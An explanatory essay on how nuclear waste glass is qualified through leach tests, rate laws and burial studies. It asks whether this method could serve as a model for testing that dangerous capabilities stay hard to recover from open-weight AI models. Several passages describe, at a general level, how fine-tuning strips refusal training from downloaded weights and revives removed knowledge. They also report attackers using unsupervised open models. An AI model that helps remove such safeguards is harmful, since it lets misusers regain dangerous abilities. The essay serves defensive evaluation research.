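# Nuclear waste glass as a model for making dangerous AI capabilities hard to recover from model weights

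## What is being compared, and why would anyone compare them?

High-level nuclear waste is the intensely radioactive residue of plutonium production and nuclear power. Several countries turn it into glass for eventual burial. They melt the waste with glass-forming material, a process called vitrification, and pour the melt into steel canisters. Before a canister is accepted for burial, its makers have to show that water will draw the radioactive elements out of the glass only very slowly. They run leach tests, which expose glass to water and measure what dissolves, and compare the results with those for a benchmark glass. They also model what water will do to the glass over thousands of years. Engineers call the whole set of tests, models, controls and acceptance rules "qualification".

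AI developers have a roughly similar problem and no settled way of dealing with it. Some want to publish a model that is good at most things but bad at, say, designing pathogens, and to be confident that it will stay bad at this after strangers download it and train it further. Whether they can learn anything from the people who make waste glass depends on how the glass holds radioactive waste and how model weights hold capabilities.

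### Waste in glass

In *High-level waste*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the term to include both spent reactor fuel and the highly radioactive liquids and solids left over from reprocessing. In reprocessing, a plant dissolves used fuel in acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium. Vitrification plants mostly handle these leftovers, which can deliver a fatal dose during a short direct exposure. According to the NRC, strontium-90 and caesium-137 have half-lives of about 30 years, and plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Only radioactive decay eventually makes the waste harmless, and that can take hundreds of thousands of years.

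Much of the American waste is still liquid or sludge in old tanks. Hanford, the former plutonium works in Washington State, has about 56 million gallons in 177 underground tanks (Goel, McCloy and colleagues, 2019, *Challenges with vitrification of Hanford High-Level Waste (HLW) to borosilicate glass*). Sixty-eight of those tanks had known leaks, and about 5,700 cubic metres of waste had already escaped (Pegg, 2015, *Turning nuclear waste into glass*).

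The Savannah River Site in South Carolina has been turning its tank waste into glass since March 1996. According to the Department of Energy's *Fact Sheet* (2026), operators mix the waste with frit, a sand-like borosilicate glass, heat the mixture to nearly 2,100 °F (about 1,150 °C), and pour the melt into steel canisters ten feet tall. They have filled 4,500 canisters and expect to fill about 7,440. The filled canisters stay in concrete vaults on the site because the United States has not yet picked a repository for them.

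Glass is used to hold nuclear waste mainly because it can take in almost anything. Jantzen, in *Development of Glass Matrices for HLW Radioactive Wastes*, a handbook chapter from the Savannah River laboratory, writes that high-level waste contains about three-quarters of the elements in the periodic table, in proportions that vary from plant to plant. A crystalline ceramic has a fixed site for each kind of atom, so its designer must know where every element will go. Glass is disordered and tolerates much more variation. The disorder also makes it fairly insensitive to radiation, which knocks atoms out of place, and the basic process (melt and pour) is simple enough to run by remote control. Pegg gives two reasons for adding boron to an ordinary silicate glass. It lowers the melting temperature, which spares the equipment, and it improves resistance to water.

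The matrix is the solid that holds the waste, in this case the glass. Waste loading is the share of the finished glass that came from the waste, measured in grams of waste oxides per 100 grams of glass. Jantzen gives 10 to 25 per cent for the hottest wastes and up to 40 per cent for American defence waste. The higher American figure is somewhat misleading because it counts iron and other non-radioactive material, and the American glass actually contains less radioactivity. Goel and colleagues explain that the cost of vitrification rises in direct proportion to the volume of glass, so operators want to pack in as much waste as they can without spoiling the glass.

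The most important feature of waste glass for this comparison is that the waste becomes part of the glass itself, rather than sitting inside it as coated grains. *Vitrification of radioactive waste* (Advocat, Dussossoy and Petitjean, 2008), an entry in the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, states that some thirty radioactive elements are confined by chemical bonds with the oxides that form the glass network, "not by coating". In Jantzen's account, silicon and boron atoms sit among oxygen atoms, and shared oxygens link these units into chains and rings. Other oxygens belong to only one unit and carry a negative charge, which holds positive ions such as caesium and strontium in place.

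Most of the dangerous elements in high-level waste glass bond into the glass network, but there are exceptions. Advocat and colleagues say that some short-lived noble metals, such as ruthenium and palladium, do not join the network, but the team sees no harm to containment from this. Batyukhnova, of the Russian waste enterprise Radon, describes encapsulation as a second way that waste glasses immobilise hazardous constituents.

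Bonded atoms can still escape if water attacks the glass. Jantzen says groundwater seeping through a burial site is the most likely way for them to get from the canister to living things, and that durability in water is the product's most important property. Durability depends on composition. If the glass contains too little silica, the loosely held ions line up in connected channels, where water can exchange its own ions for them. With more silica, the glass network isolates those ions from one another. Because the canister's shape makes remelting impossible, the Savannah River plant controls the recipe before the mixture enters the melter and must decide whether to accept the glass before pouring it.

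### Capabilities in weights

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, billions of them or more. They make up nearly all of the model, so anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can run it.

Training sets the weights. The model starts with arbitrary numbers and receives a passage of real text with the next word hidden. The training program measures how badly the model predicted that word, as a single number called the loss, L. It then works out, for every weight w, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

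w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η is the size of the step. Repeated over an enormous body of text, this one rule produces grammar, chemistry and programming ability. Nobody assigns chemistry to particular weights, and the same weights serve many subjects. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give this entanglement as a reason it is hard to predict what else will change when a developer tries to remove one subject.

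Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. A developer might fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests, and a stranger with the weights might fine-tune it to stop refusing. All three use the same procedure, and none of them needs permission once the weights are public.

That last point separates open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from closed ones. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and serves users over the internet, so it can screen each question and answer, watch for suspicious accounts and shut them off. It loses these controls when someone downloads the weights, because the user runs the model on a private computer, where no traffic passes through the developer's filter, and can switch off any filter that came with the release. Such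 filters remain useful to an honest operator, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) acknowledges, but they cannot prevent changes to the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also observe that after release the developer can neither monitor use nor trace a misuse back to its source.

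Any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Refusal training is in the weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further fine-tuning among the ways malicious users undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives them. Waste glass differs from a wrapper because the waste is part of the glass itself.

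Developers have therefore looked for ways to keep the ability itself out of the weights, either by filtering the original training data or by unlearning, which is training that removes chosen knowledge from a finished model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for investment in such safeguards for open releases and describes them as early-stage and technically demanding.

Any such attempt divides what a model can do into a forget domain, the subject it should be bad at, and a retain domain, everything else, which it should still do well. The two usually overlap. For example, breaking into a network takes much the same knowledge as repairing it, and Tse and colleagues count defensive security work among the benefits of open models. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a removed ability by combining harmless pieces of knowledge that it kept.

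Researchers mostly measure knowledge of the forget domain with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25 per cent. Researchers can then express how hard recovery is as the steps, data, computation or money needed to bring a stripped model's score back to a stated level.

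A WMDP score is only a proxy for real harm. It measures whether a model can pick out correct answers to questions about background knowledge, but not the equipment, materials, practical skill and intent that causing harm also requires. A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because there are many ways to draw knowledge out of a model. Barez and colleagues warn that focusing too much on a few measures lets other failures go unnoticed.

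### Why the question is pressing

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the general gap at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

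These scores are general, and a model can be closer to the frontier in one subject than in another. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Even so, by any of these figures, a dangerous ability that first appears in a public closed model is likely to be available for download within a year.

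Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, is also one of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues. They point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Fine-tuning the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the immediate concern is well-resourced attackers. But once one of them has altered a model, the altered copy can spread to everybody else. Tse and colleagues also note that no one has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

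Attackers are already using such models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise since September and attributed it largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply closed models, so open weights are only one of the sources attackers use. The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited already familiar weaknesses, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. Its account shows that people with bad intentions want capable models that no developer supervises, but it is not evidence that they have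 restored an ability that a developer had removed.

### The comparison as a hypothesis

Glass makers and AI developers therefore both have to use laboratory evidence to judge, before they hand over a product, how it will behave in surroundings they will not control. The proposed correspondence is as follows.

| Waste glass | AI model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Dangerous capability | What must stay out of reach |
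| Glass | Weights | The material on which containment depends |
| Groundwater | Fine-tuning | What acts on the material after it has left its maker |
| Leach rate | Recovery cost | What a test measures |

In the last row, better glass has a lower leach rate, while a better-protected model has a higher recovery cost.

The hypothesis is that AI developers can borrow the method used to test nuclear waste glass as well as its vocabulary. Before release, a developer would put a model through a short, standard course of fine-tuning, compare the effort needed to recover the capability with that for an agreed benchmark, and infer how much effort outsiders would need after release. The hypothesis gains support if models that do well in short trials also resist recovery in longer and more inventive ones. It fails if models keep passing the short trial but the capability then proves easy to recover.

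## What do leach tests measure, and what does passing one prove?

Glass makers already have a short, standard test with an agreed benchmark, the Product Consistency Test (PCT). A laboratory grinds up some glass, leaves it in hot water for a week and measures what dissolved. American engineers needed such a test because they had to start making waste glass long before there was anywhere to bury it. According to *The Product Consistency Test (PCT)*, a history by Jantzen and Bibler, two of the test's developers, production began about twelve years before the first licence application for a federal repository. The Department of Energy therefore had to decide in advance what kind of glass a future repository would accept. The Savannah River plant had to show over at least 25 years of production that its latest glass was as durable as its first.

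### The test, step by step

ASTM, a standards body whose committees write and vote on test methods, publishes the current procedure in *Standard Test Methods for Determining Chemical Durability of Nuclear, Hazardous, and Mixed* (2021). Method A fixes every condition and is used to check production. Method B lets a laboratory change the duration, temperature, grain size or water, but the laboratory may not use the results as a consistency test for high-level waste glass.

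Method A runs as follows:

1. The laboratory crushes the glass and sieves it, keeping only grains between 0.075 and 0.150 mm across. Water attacks glass at its surface, and variation in the amount of surface per volume of water affects the test's precision more than anything else.
2. It washes the grains to remove fines, the dust that clings to them by static electricity.
3. It puts at least one gram of clean grains in a stainless steel vessel, adds 10 mL of very pure water for each gram, and seals the vessel.
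4. It keeps the vessel at 90 °C for seven days, to within 2 °C and about three and a half hours. Nobody stirs or replaces the water.
5. It cools the vessel, measures the acidity of a little of the water, filters the rest, and analyses it for the elements that came out of the glass.

The laboratory does all this at least three times for each glass. It also tests three samples of a reference glass whose behaviour it already knows, and analyses a solution of known composition. An odd result from the reference glass means something went wrong in the test, while an odd result from the solution means the measuring instruments are at fault.

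### From a concentration to a pass

The concentration of boron in the water is not enough to compare two glasses. A glass with twice as much boron in it would release twice as much for the same amount of damage. Laboratories therefore divide by the element's share of the glass, which gives the normalised release:

NC = C / f

C is the element's concentration in the water, in grams per litre, and f is the fraction of the glass's mass that the element makes up. The result, NC, is how many grams of glass per litre of water would have to dissolve completely to put that much of the element in the water.

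The benchmark makes a good example. Jantzen, Bibler and colleagues (1993), in *Characterization of the Defense Waste Processing Facility (DWPF) Environmental Assessment (EA) Glass*, found an average of 587 parts per million of boron in the water, or 0.587 grams per litre. The glass was 11.3 per cent boron oxide, so boron itself made up about 3.51 per cent of it:

0.587 / 0.0351 ≈ 16.7 grams per litre

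At 10 mL of water per gram of glass, each litre of water holds 100 grams of glass, so the benchmark glass lost about a sixth of its boron in one week. This glass is not very durable, and producers have to make glass that does better.

The Environmental Assessment (EA) glass is named after the Department of Energy's 1982 study of waste forms for Savannah River. The glass company Corning made 1,000 pounds of it so that every American producer could compare its product with the same material. It lacked the uranium in the original composition, which would have made it awkward to handle and ship. Four researchers then tested the glass in three kinds of vessel. The standard deviation for boron was about 7 per cent of the average, and the results varied more between researchers than between kinds of vessel.

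Rule 1.3 of the Department of Energy's Waste Acceptance Product Specifications requires a producer to show that the average normalised releases of lithium, sodium and boron are each lower than the benchmark's, so a good boron result cannot make up for a bad sodium result. One acceptable way is to show that the average for each type of waste is at least two standard deviations below the benchmark average.

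McClane (2019), in *Analysis of the Sludge Batch 8 (Macrobatch 10) DWPF Pour Stream Glass*, applied the rule to real radioactive glass that operators at Savannah River sampled in August 2014 as it poured into a canister. The water held about 12.2 milligrams of boron per litre and the glass was 1.46 per cent boron, so the normalised release was 0.84 grams per litre. The table compares McClane's results with the benchmark figures from Jantzen and colleagues, all in grams per litre.

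| Element | Benchmark average | Two standard deviations below it | Savannah River glass, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 16.7 | 14.3 | 0.84 |
| Lithium | 9.6 | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| Sodium | 13.3 | 11.5 | 1.26 |

The glass passed easily. Its boron release was about a seventeenth of the highest value that would have satisfied the two-deviation rule.

McClane also tested the benchmark glass alongside the production glass and got 20.4 grams per litre for boron, 22 per cent above the published figure. The margin was so wide that this didn't change the result. It could matter for a glass close to the limit, because a high benchmark reading makes the rule easier to meet. Testing the two glasses together gives some protection, since an oven that runs a little hot should raise both results.

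McClane's report came out almost five years after the pour, and a plant that fills canisters every week cannot wait that long. It doesn't have to, because the specification lets producers compare their glass with the benchmark "either directly or indirectly". Savannah River does it indirectly, using models that relate the recipe to durability, so the leach test on a poured sample checks the system that approved the glass.

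### A tighter limit at Hanford

Hanford has a different limit for its low-activity glass, which holds the larger part of the tank waste, left after operators have removed most of the radioactivity. Its normalised releases of boron, sodium and silicon must each not exceed 4 grams per litre. The EA glass would fail by a wide margin on boron and sodium, but its silicon release of 3.9 grams per litre would just pass. Researchers have made trial glasses that exceed the limit, partly to check that their models correctly separate acceptable recipes from unacceptable ones.

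The less radioactive glass has the tighter limit, but the two limits apply to different products with different disposal plans, and neither is a general threshold for safe glass. To interpret a statement that a glass "passed the PCT", a reader needs to know which limit was used.

Hanford has only recently begun to make this glass. In September 2025, the plant was in one of its final tests before real waste entered the melters (Washington State Department of Ecology, *Cleanup Catchup*, 2025). A year after production started, it had treated 250,000 gallons (The Daily Chronicle, *1 year later, Eastern Washington state plant ramps up radioactive waste treatment*, 2026), less than 0.5% of what the site's tanks hold.

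The Department of Energy plans to set some of the waste at its Hanford Site in grout, a cement-like solid, instead of glass. The site's *Event Calendar* for August 2026 advertised a public meeting on permit changes for this "glass plus grout" strategy. Grout holds waste differently from glass, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Even the choice of which elements to measure depends on the material.

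### Why boron can stand in for technetium

The three elements in the acceptance rule, lithium, sodium and boron, are mostly ordinary ingredients of the glass and are not among the dangerous elements. Laboratories measure them as tracers because they are plentiful and easy to detect, and because researchers have shown that they leach out at least as fast as the radioactive elements.

The important comparison is with technetium-99, a long-lived fission product that makes up about four parts per million of the glass by mass. Jantzen and Bibler write that it leaves high-level waste glass faster than any other radioactive element, and that its maximum normalised release is the same as that of boron, lithium and sodium. So no radioactive element should have escaped in a larger proportion than boron, which shows how much of the glass has reacted.

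ASTM advises laboratories to choose tracer elements that neither form new solids nor reach the limit of what the water can dissolve. Silicon is a poor choice on both counts. In the benchmark test, its normalised release was 3.9 grams per litre, against 16.7 for boron from the same grains in the same water. An analyst who measured only silicon would have estimated less than a quarter of the damage that boron indicates.

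Researchers established the link with technetium through years of intense study, according to Jantzen and Bibler, who cite eight papers from 1979 to 1996. The experiments included American and French glasses, and some used salty water or simulations of the groundwater at possible burial sites. A routine boron measurement counts as evidence about radioactivity only because of this work.

The link also holds only for the kind of glass in which researchers established it. Argonne National Laboratory developed a waste form that was about a quarter glass and three-quarters ceramic, mostly a mineral called sodalite. All of its boron was in the glass, so measuring boron could not detect damage to the ceramic. Laboratories also had to measure chlorine, which occurs in the sodalite and in salt crystals but not in the glass. A material with several parts needs a tracer for each part that could release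 something harmful.

AI developers who rely on WMDP scores are also using a tracer. They would need similar evidence that a model's score and its dangerous abilities recover together, and they might need new evidence for a different kind of model or removal method.

### How the designers built the test

The Savannah River Laboratory began work on the test in 1986, ten years before the plant first handled radioactive waste. It first reviewed existing tests. The nuclear industry had tests from the Materials Characterization Center (MCC), a laboratory at Hanford's research arm, but these took about 28 days. Tests for commercial glass and municipal waste took between an hour and two days. Some laboratories ran tests at room temperature, and one procedure used a pressurised steam oven at 121 °C.

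The designers judged these tests by five criteria:

- The result had to depend mainly on the glass, and to reveal differences in its composition and uniformity.
- The test had to be short. The plant needed results from thousands of samples before it opened, and a long test left more time for accidents such as power cuts.
- Operators had to be able to perform it with mechanical arms behind thick shielding.
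- It had to be precise enough that a laboratory would rarely misjudge a glass.
- The people planning the repository had to accept its results.

No existing test met all five criteria. MCC-3, which used crushed glass and constant stirring, came closest. The designers kept the crushed glass, shortened the test and tried running it without stirring.

In 1987 three researchers at the laboratory tried the first version on three glasses: a uniform one, a partly crystallised one and one that had separated into different glassy parts. They could rank the glasses correctly after a single day, but their results were most precise after seven. One researcher's repeated results differed by 2 to 3 per cent, and different researchers' results by 5 to 7 per cent. They found that the test didn't need stirring but that the water had to be filtered. Seven days was therefore the time that gave the most repeatable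 results, and it is unrelated to how long water takes to affect glass in a repository.

A larger trial followed in 1988 and 1989. It was a round robin, in which seven laboratories, including Argonne, Corning and two universities, tested the same four glasses by the same written procedure so that the organisers could see how far the results differed. Each laboratory tested the glasses at least once a week for three weeks. Each also analysed a solution of known composition, which let the organisers separate mistakes in the chemical analysis from differences in how people carried out the test.

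A single researcher's results varied by about 2 per cent, and the pooled variation within and between laboratories was 7.5 to 10 per cent. The MCC, which ran the trial, concluded that an experienced laboratory could tell apart two glasses that differed by 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This was about four times better than with MCC-1, an older test on solid blocks.

These figures probably make the test look slightly more precise than it is. The MCC crushed and sieved all the glass before sending it out with clean vessels and filters, so the participants could not differ in how they prepared the grains, the step that affects precision most. McClane's high reading for the benchmark glass, thirty years later, suggests that results can vary more when each laboratory prepares its own grains.

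The round robin also showed that fine dust on the grains was adding an unpredictable amount to the results, so the designers introduced the washing step. A separate study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory suggested that washing makes repeated results agree better but may make good and bad glasses slightly harder to tell apart.

Until then, the laboratories had mostly tested non-radioactive imitations of waste glass. Argonne and Savannah River next repeated the test on radioactive glass, using remote manipulators to grind, sieve, wash and leach it. Their results for boron, sodium, lithium and silicon agreed within 10 per cent. This check was important because the test would have to work on radioactive glass once production began.

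The designers still had to get other people to accept the procedure. Between 1990 and 1994 they submitted successive versions to ASTM, whose nuclear committee included waste producers, repository planners and staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The subcommittee voted on it first, then the full committee, then the whole society. Nobody voted against it, though several members sent comments that led to changes. The test became a standard in late 1994.

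The test was less precise for a material other than ordinary glass. Before ASTM widened the standard in 2002 to cover mixtures of glass and ceramic, four laboratories tested Argonne's sodalite waste form. Their boron results had a relative standard deviation of 19 per cent between laboratories, about twice the pooled figure for ordinary glass, although the procedure was nearly the same.

### What a pass establishes

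Passing the PCT shows that a glass's composition and durability are within a range its producer understands. Jantzen and Bibler describe the reasoning as a chain in which control of the process gives control of the composition, which gives control of how fast the glass dissolves, which gives acceptable performance. The PCT is strong evidence for the middle steps. If a plant adds too much sodium, or if the glass separates as it cools, the test is likely to reveal it.

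It is much weaker evidence for the end of the chain, and the designers knowingly accepted this. Other researchers had devised tests that imitated a repository, but the designers rejected them because the results depended mostly on the groundwater's chemistry or flow rate. A plant manager who got a bad result from such a test could not tell whether the glass was bad or the water was harsh. The designers used pure water in a sealed vessel so that only the glass varied.

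The test leaves out much of what will happen underground. Groundwater carries dissolved minerals and moves. The glass sits in large cracked blocks, not grains, and it cools as its radioactivity decays. ASTM forbids grinding tools of mild steel because that metal affects how glass reacts in water, although a repository may contain plenty of steel. These omissions are acceptable in a test of consistency, but they mean that nobody can forecast release over ten thousand years by multiplying up one week's release in the test vessel.

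ASTM offers Method A for judging whether a producer has controlled its glass consistently. It mentions long-term prediction only for the more flexible Method B, whose results would be one part of a larger body of data.

The PCT is a precedent for giving AI models a short trial and comparing the result with a benchmark, but not for inferring from that result what will happen after release. A developer who copied it faithfully could show that a new model resists a fixed set of attacks about as well as the previous one did, which would be useful, particularly to a company that releases a model every few months. The test would not show how well the model would resist someone who trains it for longer or in another way.

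Glass researchers use other tests to measure what the PCT does not. MCC-1 exposes a solid block of glass to still water, usually for about 28 days. A block is closer to what a canister holds than grains are, but it has far less surface for the same weight, so it releases less material and the release is harder to measure precisely.

In the single-pass flow-through test, fresh water runs continuously over the glass and carries away whatever dissolves. This isolates the initial rate, which is how fast glass dissolves in clean water, before dissolved material builds up and slows the reaction. The PCT cannot isolate that rate because its water stands still and grows more concentrated, so it gives an average over seven days of changing conditions.

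The vapour hydration test (VHT) speeds up ageing by exposing glass to steam, often at 200 °C. Hanford's engineers rely on both the VHT and the PCT. *Phase 1 ILAW PCT and VHT Model Development* (Muller, Gan and Pegg, 2024) covers work on models of both tests for low-activity glass. Using heat to speed up a reaction may also change the reaction, so ASTM asks anyone who runs the PCT at another temperature to note whether the mechanism has changed.

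Jantzen and Bibler compare how long the benchmark glass took to reach the same stage of corrosion in tests that speed up corrosion by different amounts. In steam at 200 °C, it took six days. In water at 90 °C, it took 56 days with 20,000 square metres of glass surface per cubic metre of water, and more than 313 days with 2,000. The standard PCT uses about 2,000 square metres per cubic metre and lasts seven days.

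## How is a seven-day test stretched to thousands of years, and when has that gone wrong?

Repository planners use short tests to learn how water corrodes glass, build a mathematical model of the process, and run the model forward thousands of years. The forecast's accuracy depends mostly on how well they have understood the mechanism.

### How water attacks glass

Two chemical reactions cause most of the damage to the glass, according to *Forty years of durability assessment of nuclear waste glass by standard methods* (Thorpe, Neeway and colleagues, 2021). In ion exchange, hydrogen from the water replaces loosely held ions such as sodium and lithium, which leave the glass. In hydrolysis, water breaks the bonds that join silicon and boron to oxygen, and the network formed by those bonds breaks down. Ion exchange is faster, but the surface soon runs short of sodium and lithium, and hydrolysis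 then controls how fast the glass corrodes.

Corrosion can go through three stages. In Stage I, the water is still nearly clean and the glass dissolves at the initial rate, which flow-through tests isolate. Researchers call the upper limit of this rate the forward rate, which occurs in very dilute water, but some papers use the two terms interchangeably.

Stage II begins once enough silica has built up in the water. Some of the silica links up again to form a gel on the glass surface, and water has to pass through this layer to reach fresh glass. Corrosion slows by several orders of magnitude, to the residual rate.

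Stage III is a return to fast corrosion, and many glasses never show it. It seems to happen when zeolites, a family of aluminium silicate minerals, crystallise and remove silica from the water, which lets more glass dissolve. Zeolites may also weaken the gel.

Glass in a sealed test can leave Stage I quickly. In one still-water experiment at 90 °C that Thorpe and colleagues cite, the dissolution rate after seven days was already 43 times lower than the forward rate.

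### The rate law

The usual equation for the speed of dissolution is:

r = k₀ · ν · a^(±η) · e^(−Eₐ/RT) · [1 − (Q/K)^σ]

Thorpe and colleagues define the symbols as follows:

- r is the dissolution rate, in grams per square metre of glass per day, as measured by one chosen element.
- k₀ is the intrinsic rate constant of the glass.
- ν is the stoichiometric coefficient, which accounts for how much of the chosen element the glass contains.
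- a is the activity, or effective concentration, of hydrogen ions in the water, and η expresses how strongly the rate depends on it. The sign of η can change because both acid and alkali speed up the attack.
- Eₐ is the activation energy, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature.
- Q is the ion activity product, which rises as dissolved glass accumulates in the water, and K is the value of Q at saturation.
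- σ is the Temkin coefficient, which researchers normally set to 1 for borosilicate glass.

The temperature term explains why laboratories heat their samples. Much of the recent data comes from the International Simple Glass (ISG), a six-oxide recipe that laboratories use for comparison. Its activation energy in alkaline water is between about 70 and 80 kilojoules per mole. At 77 kilojoules per mole, the equation gives a forward rate about 260 times as high at 90 °C as at 25 °C. A week in the oven would then be equivalent to about five years at room temperature, which is still far shorter than the lifetime of a repository.

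The saturation term is the part in square brackets. In clean water, Q is zero, so the bracket equals one and the glass dissolves at the forward rate. When Q reaches nine-tenths of K, the rate falls to a tenth of the forward rate. When Q equals K, the bracket is zero and the equation gives a dissolution rate of zero.

Real glass does not stop corroding, so modellers have to add other processes. The model for Hanford's low-activity glass includes a constant rate of ion exchange that keeps the total rate above zero. The French model GRAAL adds a protective layer through which water and dissolved elements must diffuse. *Toward the Performance* (2026) gives a typical equation from current models of radioactive release. It multiplies the same core expression by the exposed surface area and by correction factors for radiation, the leachate and the surface.

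### A thousand years at each rate

An unstirred test on ISG in pure water at 25 °C gave an initial rate of 0.005 grams per square metre per day. A thousand years is about 365,250 days, and the glass has a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre, or 2.5 million grams per cubic metre. If the initial rate never dropped:

0.005 × 365,250 ≈ 1,826 grams per square metre

1,826 / 2,500,000 ≈ 0.00073 metres, or 0.73 millimetres

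A stirred version of the test gave 0.007 grams per square metre per day, which would raise the answer to about a millimetre.

*Dynamics of self-reorganization explains passivation of silicate glasses* reports that the residual rate for borosilicate waste glass is three to five orders of magnitude below the initial rate. The glass would lose 0.73 millimetres in 1,000 years at the initial rate, but only between 0.73 micrometres and about 7 nanometres (a few dozen atoms) at the residual rate. Over 100,000 years, it would lose about 7 centimetres at the initial rate and less than a tenth of a millimetre at the highest residual rate.

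The lower figures are rough because they combine one glass's initial rate with a general range for the drop, and because the residual rate is not really constant. In a test on ISG at 50 °C, it was still falling after 454 days. Waste glass also cracks as it cools in the canister, which exposes more surface to water. But no plausible correction is as large as the gap between the two rates, so a long-term forecast depends mainly on whether the glass reaches the slow stage and stays there.

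### From short tests to a long forecast

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Evaluation of Long-Term Behavior of Materials* (2020) describes how to use laboratory data to forecast how materials will behave over tens of thousands of years. Researchers first specify which materials the repository will contain, what water could reach them, and how temperature and chemistry might change. They also look for natural or ancient materials that have been through similar conditions.

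The next step is testing, which uses four kinds of test. Attribute tests measure fixed properties such as density. Characterisation tests establish the degradation mechanism, and must cover a wider range of conditions than expected in the repository so that researchers learn what makes the mechanism change. Accelerated tests speed up degradation, and researchers who use them must account for any change of mechanism caused by the harsher conditions. Service condition tests keep to the conditions expected underground.

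Researchers use these results to build a model. They then check its predictions against confirmation tests, whose results they did not use to build the model or set its parameters. If the predictions and the results disagree, the researchers revise the model or run more tests.

ASTM expects the tests to last less than about 20 years. The results supply the numbers for a model of the processes that control corrosion, and ASTM says they "are not extrapolated to longer times". ASTM is wary of the word "validation" because nobody can compare a model's predictions with events thousands of years away. In this field, validation means giving good reasons for confidence in the model, such as a well-supported mechanism, outside review, and agreement with field tests and analogues.

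The equivalent for AI would be a theory of how fine-tuning restores a capability, with parameters that short trials could measure.

### Buying time with surface area

Besides heat, laboratories speed up corrosion by exposing more glass to less water. Dissolved material then builds up sooner, and the test reaches the later stages sooner. To compare different tests, researchers multiply the surface area of the glass, S, by the time, t, and divide by the volume of water, V:

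progress = (S/V) × t

In the standard PCT, the ratio of glass surface area to water volume is 2,000 per metre, and multiplying it by the test's 7 days gives 14,000 days per metre. A solid block with 10 square metres of surface per cubic metre of water would take 1,400 days, nearly four years, to reach the same value. Jantzen and Bibler list cases in which researchers used this product to relate week-long tests to longer tests on crushed glass, tests on blocks, and burials.

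The conversion is only approximate. Thorpe and colleagues report when SON68, a non-radioactive copy of the French waste glass, reached its residual rate in pure water at 90 °C:

| Surface per volume of water (per metre) | Days to reach the residual rate | Product (days per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 365 | 4,380 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 |

If the rule were exact, the three numbers in the last column would be equal. Scaling the crushed-glass result alone to the first vessel would have predicted the slowdown after about four and a half years, but it came after one year.

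The rule may also not apply at all beyond a certain point. *Performance of a Buried Radioactive High Level Waste (HLW) Glass* (Jantzen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2006) puts that point at a product of about 20,000, where the mechanism may change for some glasses. The PCT's product is slightly lower.

### Checks against old glass

Jantzen, Kaplan and colleagues studied one of the few burials of glass containing real high-level waste. In 1980, researchers at Savannah River made the glass from the contents of one of the site's tanks. They buried it in a lysimeter, a container of soil built to collect the water that drains through. Less than 0.5 per cent of the caesium and strontium leached out, and over 99 per cent of that stayed within 8 centimetres of the glass. The surrounding sediment contained no detectable plutonium, americium, curium, neptunium or ruthenium. A seven-day test on the same glass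 had also indicated good durability.

The glass was in the ground for only 15 of the 24 years described in the study as burial. It spent the other nine in a cooler at 16 °C, still in contact with moist sediment. Lysimeter measurements cover only the first eight years.

The result is a good illustration of why ASTM insists on a mechanism. Suppose that the full 0.5 per cent had escaped in 24 years. At a constant rate, all of it would be gone in 4,800 years. But the researchers found that diffusion controlled the leaching, in which case the loss grows with the square root of time and would reach only about 10 per cent after 10,000 years. (Caesium-137 and strontium-90 would have decayed long before then, so the arithmetic matters only for a longer-lived element that behaved in the same way.)

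In an older burial at Chalk River in Canada, researchers put blocks of radioactive glass in the ground without containers in 1959 and 1960. When they dug up the blocks in 1978, they estimated that about 0.4 micrometres of the surface had gone. Radioactive elements had leached about a hundred times more slowly than laboratory tests had predicted, which researchers attributed to the lower temperature in the field.

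A Russian glass called K-26, which holds waste from a nuclear power station, did less well. *Corrosion of low level vitrified radioactive waste in a loamy soil* (Ojovan, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that its corrosion had slowed over 16 years to 0.22 micrograms per square centimetre per day. This is still nearly half the laboratory rate for ISG in Stage I. K-26 contains a lot of sodium, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

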